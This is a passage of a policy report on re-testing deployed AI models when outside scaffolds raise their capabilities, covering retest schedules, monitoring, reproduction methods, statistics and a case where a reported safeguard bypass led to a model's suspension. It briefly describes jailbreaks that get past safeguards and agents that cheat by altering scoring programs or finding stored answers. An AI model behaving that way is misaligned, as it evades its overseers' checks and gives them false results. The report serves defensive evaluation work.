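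SB 53 could still require a developer to retest a model because of an outside scaffold, since it obliges large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promised a retest whenever a public scaffold raised a model's score by ten points, the company would have to keep that promise. But it has little incentive to make one, because each promise adds a commitment it could break.

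A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it uses to comply with the law, as Anthropic says it does for laws such as SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised this arrangement, calling Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. The three-to-six-month schedule for Risk Reports comes from the voluntary policy, which Anthropic can change.

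New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that California and New York already require companies to test their models and to publish safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic proposes adding regular risk reports and regular work by independent evaluators. If Anthropic is right that these would be additions, neither state's law currently requires the kind of scheduled public reassessment that would detect gains from outside scaffolds.

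### The dispute over fixed intervals

Companies reasonably object that fixed intervals don't account for risk. A model far below the threshold has the same testing schedule as one just under it, even though a new scaffold could make the second model dangerous a week after its latest test.

Repeated evaluations also take up the time of people who could be testing newer and more dangerous models. Suppose a company has five models on the market and retests each one every three months. If every assessment takes 20 working days, as some outside assessments do, this comes to

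5 × 4 × 20 = 400 working days a year

of a testing team's time. Retesting only the most capable model every six months would take 40. If an attacker can easily use the newest model, the company may learn little of practical value from testing the old ones. Anthropic's experience with its three-month rule suggests a further cost, because a team that rushes to meet a deadline may do worse elicitation and produce a falsely reassuring result.

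The main argument for retesting at fixed intervals is that nobody can reliably say when outside methods have improved enough to matter. Small improvements can add up even if none seems important. If five new techniques each add 4 points to a model's score over a year, a model that started at 22 reaches 42 and crosses a threshold of 40. A company that waits for a single "material" change might never retest the model. Companies also have commercial reasons to decide that an awkward outside result isn't material, whereas anyone can easily see a missed deadline.

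An interval can also depend on risk. In the example, the best result users could get rose from 30 at release to 47 eight months later. If the improvement had been steady, it would have reached the threshold of 40 after

(40 − 30) / (17 / 8) ≈ 4.7 months

The developer would have tested again before then on a three-month schedule, but not on a six-month one. Six months would have been easily short enough for a model that started at 5. The weakness of this method is that it needs an estimate of future gains, and a single new scaffold can bring several months' worth at once. The developer also has to know that users could reach 30, even though its own test recorded only 22.

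The objection about staff time is much weaker if the scheduled test is small. A developer could run part of its old test in the best public scaffolds every three months, and do a full assessment only if the score had risen by more than chance would explain. The EU's provision for lighter evaluations already allows this. A short test might miss gains from a scaffold that needs weeks of adjustment, so the developer should still have to act on strong outside evidence. But it would no longer rely entirely on noticing that evidence, and its best evaluators could spend most of their time on the models closest to a threshold.

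## How is a released model evaluated again, and what can follow from the result?

Whether a scheduled date or an outside event triggers the new evaluation, someone has to find the methods worth testing, get them working and compare them fairly with the ones the developer used before release. The developer needs those results to decide whether to add new filters, limit the model to fewer users or, in the worst case, withdraw it.

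### Watching for new methods

Leaderboards for AI agents are the easiest place to start looking for new techniques, because they often name the model and link to the scaffold's code. Goemans and colleagues (2026) list GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench among the leaderboards worth watching, along with code repositories, research papers and social media. They suggest that developers could reassess deployed models continuously as new techniques appear.

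Academic papers are a slower guide because they often test models weaker than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the models tested in 12,668 papers with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4 percent of full-text papers gave the date of testing, so most of the dates are estimates. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was 3.52 points. That figure may be closer to the true gap for all papers, or researchers who record dates may also take more care to use recent models. Either way, a developer often can't tell from a paper how much a technique would add to its own newer model.

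Some methods never appear in public. The state-sponsored group that built a scaffold on Claude Code in 2025, for example, had no reason to submit it to a public leaderboard. A developer is more likely to find such a system in its own usage records, or to hear of it from a victim or another company.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles to this kind of monitoring, which CAISI collected from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Developers may not know how a customer's product uses their model unless the customer tells them. Reading usage logs can invade users' privacy or break promises to business customers. People who notice a problem are often unsure where to report it, and the public databases of AI incidents use different criteria.

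Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system still works as intended, stays in service, serves its users well, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules, and benefits society. Much of this work looks for systems that have become worse. A developer worried about the elicitation gap has to look for systems that have become more capable, and customers have little reason to report that their agent suddenly does much better.

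The CAISI report gathers practitioners' views and doesn't test any monitoring method. It leaves open what should prompt a re-evaluation and when a developer can stop, for example after withdrawing a model or releasing a stronger one. Withdrawing a model is a good reason to stop if nobody can still use it, but releasing a stronger one is a poor reason if the old model is still sold and is cheaper or has weaker safeguards.

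A developer's release history can also leave out changes that affect an agent's performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose performance changed outside the recorded releases. Changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement until the analysis corrected for them. This was a single deployment, but it gives two good reasons to rerun the old configuration alongside the new one and score both the same way.

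### Choosing what to test

No team can reproduce every new technique, so the developer has to choose which ones to reproduce. It should consider how closely a finding relates to a serious threat, how large the gain is, what the method costs to use and how easily other people can copy it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a similar scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It has four criteria:

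- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily someone can obtain the technique

Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The same criteria would work for scaffolds if the developer added the cost of computation, which can be much higher for a scaffold than for a jailbreak. The table applies these criteria to four invented findings.

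| Finding | Importance | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A free scaffold adds 12 points on a hacking benchmark and costs $8 per attempt | High: the threat is serious and anyone can copy the method | Reproduce it within days |
| A paper reports a 20-point gain in mathematics with a two-year-old model | Low: the task has little connection to serious harm, and newer models may not benefit | Include it in the next scheduled test |
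| A security firm reports a large gain but keeps its system private | Uncertain: few people can use it, but others may build something similar | Ask the firm to run the developer's test tasks |
| A forum post describes a prompt that gets past a hacking filter | Depends on whether weaker models can do the same work | Send the same request to weaker models |

At least one test should combine the best scaffold with a large token budget and a helpful-only version of the model.

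### Reproducing the method

The developer should first try to reproduce the published result on the benchmark the scaffold's makers used. If it can't, a low score on its own tests may only mean that it installed the scaffold incorrectly.

The scaffold then has to work with the developer's original test suite, which may run without internet access or require answers in a particular format. When METR moved Claude Code and Codex into its own test system, it added messages showing the agent how many tokens remained and made the software retry requests that had timed out. Starace had to patch the evaluation software before Gemini could use its own web search together with other tools. The developer should record such changes, because it is unfair to compare a scaffold that got two weeks of adjustment with one that got none.

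The developer then runs the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same model version and token budget, to see whether the new design itself helps. It shouldn't rely on the old scaffold's score from before release, since the hosted system or the test software may have changed. It should also run the new scaffold with the larger budget that determined users would allow, which gives a better idea of what those users could achieve.

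METR checked whether a token budget was too small by calculating what each agent would have scored if every run unfinished by a given number of tokens had counted as a failure. A score still rising at the budget limit suggests that the agent needed more tokens.

Thangarajah and colleagues recommend reporting results from at least one scaffold that the model was not trained in, and ideally from several. They note that Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers already report results from several. A re-evaluation should also try more than one new scaffold, because any single one may suit the model badly.

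### Checking the runs

A surprising score may come from faulty test software. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. A developer should check the old scaffold's failures just as carefully, since correcting only the new scaffold's would exaggerate the gain.

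The developer should decide in advance how to handle crashes. Starace reran attempts that had crashed or never started, but not those that had ended in a wrong answer, because rerunning those would have given the agent extra chances. Starace also checked the results using only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once. If the conclusion depends on how crashes are handled, the developer should fix the fault and run the test again.

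Cheating can inflate the gain, for example if the new scaffold lets the agent find the stored answers or alter the scoring program. METR had a language model scan every run for cheating, and a person reviewed the runs it flagged.

Leaked answers are a problem for web-connected agents. A model whose weights haven't changed since release can't have memorised anything new, but a scaffold with a browser can find answers posted last week. The answers to the GAIA questions Starace used are public, and Starace did not carry out a planned further test on questions with secret answers. If the old scaffold had no browser, a higher score from leaked answers could look exactly like a gain in capability. The developer can block known sources of answers and search the transcripts for visits to them. Fresh tasks give better protection, and they also help if the scaffold's makers adjusted its prompts to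 suit a public benchmark.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 120 hacking tasks and must add protections if its model can solve 50 percent of tasks like these. The model attempts each task once in the old scaffold and once in the new one, with the same token budget.

| | New scaffold succeeds | New scaffold fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold succeeds | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Old scaffold fails | 24 | 60 | 84 |
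| Total | 54 | 66 | 120 |

The score has risen from 30 to 45 percent. The gain depends only on the 30 tasks where the results differ:

(24 − 6) / 120 = 15 points

Its standard error is

√(24 + 6 − (24 − 6)² / 120) / 120 ≈ 4.4 points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 6.5 to 23.5 points. Testing both scaffolds on the same 120 tasks makes the estimate more precise without requiring more runs. With two separate sets of 120 tasks, the interval would have run from about 3 to 27 points.

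If the two scaffolds were equally good, each of the 30 differing results would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, would then happen in about one of every 700 such comparisons, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The developer knows less about whether the model has reached the threshold. The standard error of the new score is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 120) ≈ 4.5 points

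so its interval runs from about 36 to 54 percent. The measured score is below 50 percent, but the developer can't rule out that the true success rate is above it. The old scaffold's interval, about 22 to 38 percent, had stayed well clear of the threshold.

Even a few faulty runs would noticeably change the score. If reviewers found that 4 of the 24 new successes came from cheating, the score would fall to 41.7 percent, but the top of the interval would still be just above 50 percent. If the scoring program had instead rejected three correct answers from the new scaffold, the score would rise to 47.5 percent.

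An attacker can also use both scaffolds, which together solved 60 of the 120 tasks, or exactly 50 percent. That score is partly due to having two attempts at each task, and two attempts with the new scaffold alone might do as well. But if attackers can retry without getting caught, a threshold based on a single attempt is too lenient.

### Acting on an uncertain result

The developer in this example should act as though the model may have crossed the threshold. It can add protections that are easy to remove later, such as stricter hacking filters, while it runs a larger test. Waiting would be risky because the gap between the measured score and the threshold has shrunk from 20 points to 5, and another scaffold could close it.

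The developer should use new tasks for the larger test. About 380 tasks would narrow the interval around a score of 45 percent to 5 points either way. Repeating the original 120 would reduce the effect of luck in individual runs, but it wouldn't show how the model does on other tasks of the same kind.

The developer should decide how it will interpret the result before seeing it. Suppose it will remove the temporary protections only if the whole confidence interval for the model's success rate lies below 50 percent. To meet that rule, the model could solve no more than 49 of 120 tasks, or 41 percent. With 380 tasks, it could solve almost 45 percent. A developer with a small test suite would therefore have to keep protections on some models that might meet the rule with a larger suite, which is a good commercial reason to pay for more tasks.

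### Cost, independence and access

The computing cost of such a test is modest. Five attempts at each of 120 tasks in two scaffolds come to 1,200 runs, or about $12,000 at AISI's average of $10 per run. Staff time may cost more. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each transcript and reads one from each scaffold for the 30 tasks with differing results, the 60 transcripts take 30 hours. Adapting a complicated scaffold could take weeks. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the CAISI workshops described monitoring long agent tasks as especially expensive and said qualified staff were hard to hire.

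The developer can usually run the test soonest, because it already has the original tasks, the old scaffold and a helpful-only version of the model. It also has a commercial interest in a low score, so someone else should repeat the test when the result is as close to the threshold as 45 percent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that outside assessors often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a threshold. Their repeat tests often reveal mistakes in the original test, or show that the model is unexpectedly sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

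To repeat a test, outsiders need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies often find this difficult to arrange and that few organisations can do the work well. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and it describes their practices but does not set standards for them.

Outside testers need more than ordinary customer access. Filters can hide a model's capabilities, and request limits can prevent testers from completing enough runs, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In the example, outside testers would need the helpful-only version with filters off and enough capacity for 1,200 runs. To check an old result, they would also need access to the same model after the developer had replaced it.

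Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, while access to the model's internal workings might suit an evaluation that a deployment decision depends on. The example falls into the second group, although testers can try a published scaffold with black-box access. To reduce the risk of leaks, a company can give testers only the information they need and accounts that expire automatically.

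Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI can run the same tests on several companies' models. They may also be able to use classified material that developers can't, such as secret software flaws. Independent evaluators have less of a stake in the product or government policy, but a workshop participant told CAISI that their tests are often one-off. A contract that lets an evaluator return every few months would suit re-evaluation much better. The developer would still run the quick first test, and the evaluator would repeat any test with a result near a threshold.

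### Responses for a hosted model

A new filter is usually the least disruptive response. The developer trains a classifier, a smaller model that recognises dangerous requests or answers, and uses it to block them or pass them to a weaker model. The developer then repeats the hacking tasks with the filter on and measures how many legitimate requests it blocks. The model's underlying ability stays the same, so the filter has to keep working as people look for ways round it.

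Even a very good filter can fail under repeated attempts. If it blocks 99 percent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63 percent. In practice, however, a filter that blocks a request once will probably block a close copy, and a user who keeps triggering it gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account.

The developer can also limit tools or token budgets. In the example, if the developer found that the new scaffold solved only 35 percent of the tasks within 5 million tokens, a limit at that level would restore part of the margin. But the developer can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins, and an attacker could divide the work among several accounts. People who use agents for long programming jobs would lose a useful service. Removing tools from the developer's own products would do little to stop customers from connecting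 the model to tools on their own computers.

Vetted access lets trusted people keep using a dangerous ability. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive security work. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the government had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Vetting is harder to introduce after a general release, because the developer has to either cut off customers who already depend on the model or check them all quickly.

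Withdrawing a model stops all use of it through the developer's servers, including harmless use. It makes most sense when an attack is under way or when the developer has no narrower measure that works.

### Responses for an open-weight model

None of these measures affects the copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves, but the developer can still warn people and help them defend themselves. If a new scaffold makes an open model much better at finding software flaws, the developer could run the model with that scaffold on widely used programs and report the flaws privately before describing the method in public, because warning the public too early could direct attackers to the scaffold.

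Other defences work outside the software. Goemans and colleagues give the example of screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. This screening could stop someone from obtaining dangerous material even if an AI model had helped them design it.

The developer can also be stricter about the next release. Suppose a published model gained 15 percentage points from outside scaffolds, and its successor scores 40 percent against a threshold of 50 percent. Another gain of that size would take the successor to 55 percent. The developer could host the successor first, test it in the new scaffolds, and publish the weights only if it stayed well below the threshold.

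### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model in two forms, with stronger safeguards on Fable. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day.

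Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, also identifies Amazon as the source and describes the government's concern that the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. A report about a released model therefore led to its withdrawal, although Anthropic's two statements don't give the date the researchers found the bypass. The report concerned safeguards and didn't show that a new scaffold had made the model more capable.

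Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the government had so far provided only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. In a later account, Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

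Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that tried to write the exploit demonstration succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing models is the right way to judge whether the bypass gave attackers something new, and these results suggest that it didn't. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the answer.

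On this account, the bypass would score low on Anthropic's scale for how much ability it adds and how many kinds of attack it helps with. It would probably score high for ease of use, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill. A government that looked mainly at whether the safeguards had failed could reach a different conclusion from a company that looked at what an attacker would gain.

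Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable would pass the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also announced a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks for review. It promised to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock and tell the government about serious ones.

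The response was much broader than the finding. Mythos went offline because of a bypass in Fable, and American users lost access even though the order was about foreigners. If Anthropic had already been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving some American users. A developer that wants to restrict access for only some users in an emergency therefore has to build a way to check users beforehand.

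The legal basis was also unclear. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the Commerce Department acted through a private letter and that the case raised questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a second letter, in which the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

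### Should system builders and cloud providers have duties too?

A model's developer may never see the system that makes the model dangerous, so Goemans and colleagues discuss duties for other companies, mainly as options for further study.

They argue that a company whose system makes a model significantly more capable should take at least some responsibility for the risk. The company could run its own dangerous-capability evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do. This would matter most for systems built for programming, AI research or hacking. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests covered and where they fell short.

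The main practical objection is that so many different kinds of companies build on AI models. Most make products such as language-learning apps that add nothing dangerous, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that requiring frontier safety work from them would be feasible or useful. Finding the few exceptions would be difficult, though some publicize their results. When XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of its hacking platform, a regulator could have asked the company to run the platform on a standard set of tasks. But if public claims triggered the test, a company could avoid it by staying quiet. This approach also wouldn't reach a hobbyist who posts a scaffold and disappears, or a criminal group.

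Other rules could apply to whole organisations. For instance, a company could be required to carry out an internal review before it deploys a model that reasons for much longer. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can become a paperwork exercise, and that licensing could protect large companies from competition.

Cloud providers might detect misuse that neither the model's developer nor the system builder sees, particularly when someone runs an open model on rented computers. They could verify customers' identities, look for dangerous content or watch for unusual amounts of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together.

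For example, suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are developing attacks. A content filter that catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other customers would flag about 1,000 innocent customers. If the provider investigates only when a flagged customer's computing use has also risen sharply, and this is true of eight of the nine attackers and 5 percent of the innocent customers, it would investigate eight attackers and about 50 others. In practice, legitimate security firms would often meet both conditions, so the provider would also need to know which customers had a good reason for such work.

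The computation signal may be too weak to help much here. AISLE's scans of two operating systems cost less than $100 in model calls, which would hardly stand out from the usage of customers who run coding agents all day. The signal would be more useful against someone who ran thousands of attempts. Checking content is also difficult when customers rent hardware and run the model themselves, because the provider may need new privacy technology to inspect their work. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally or commercially possible even then. None of these measures would affect someone running an open model on their own machine.

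Critics may also argue that adding several unproven kinds of regulation now would spread limited staff and money too thinly. Goemans and colleagues reply that waiting until rules for models have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. This is a good argument for research and small trials, but not yet for a general duty on cloud providers. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would benefit if system builders took on some of the responsibility. However, the parent company also sells cloud computing and would face new duties there.

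The case is stronger for a narrow duty on companies that sell specialised hacking or AI-research systems. These companies know their own scaffolds and can run them on standard tasks without publishing the code. They could report a large gain to the model's developer before it appeared on any leaderboard.
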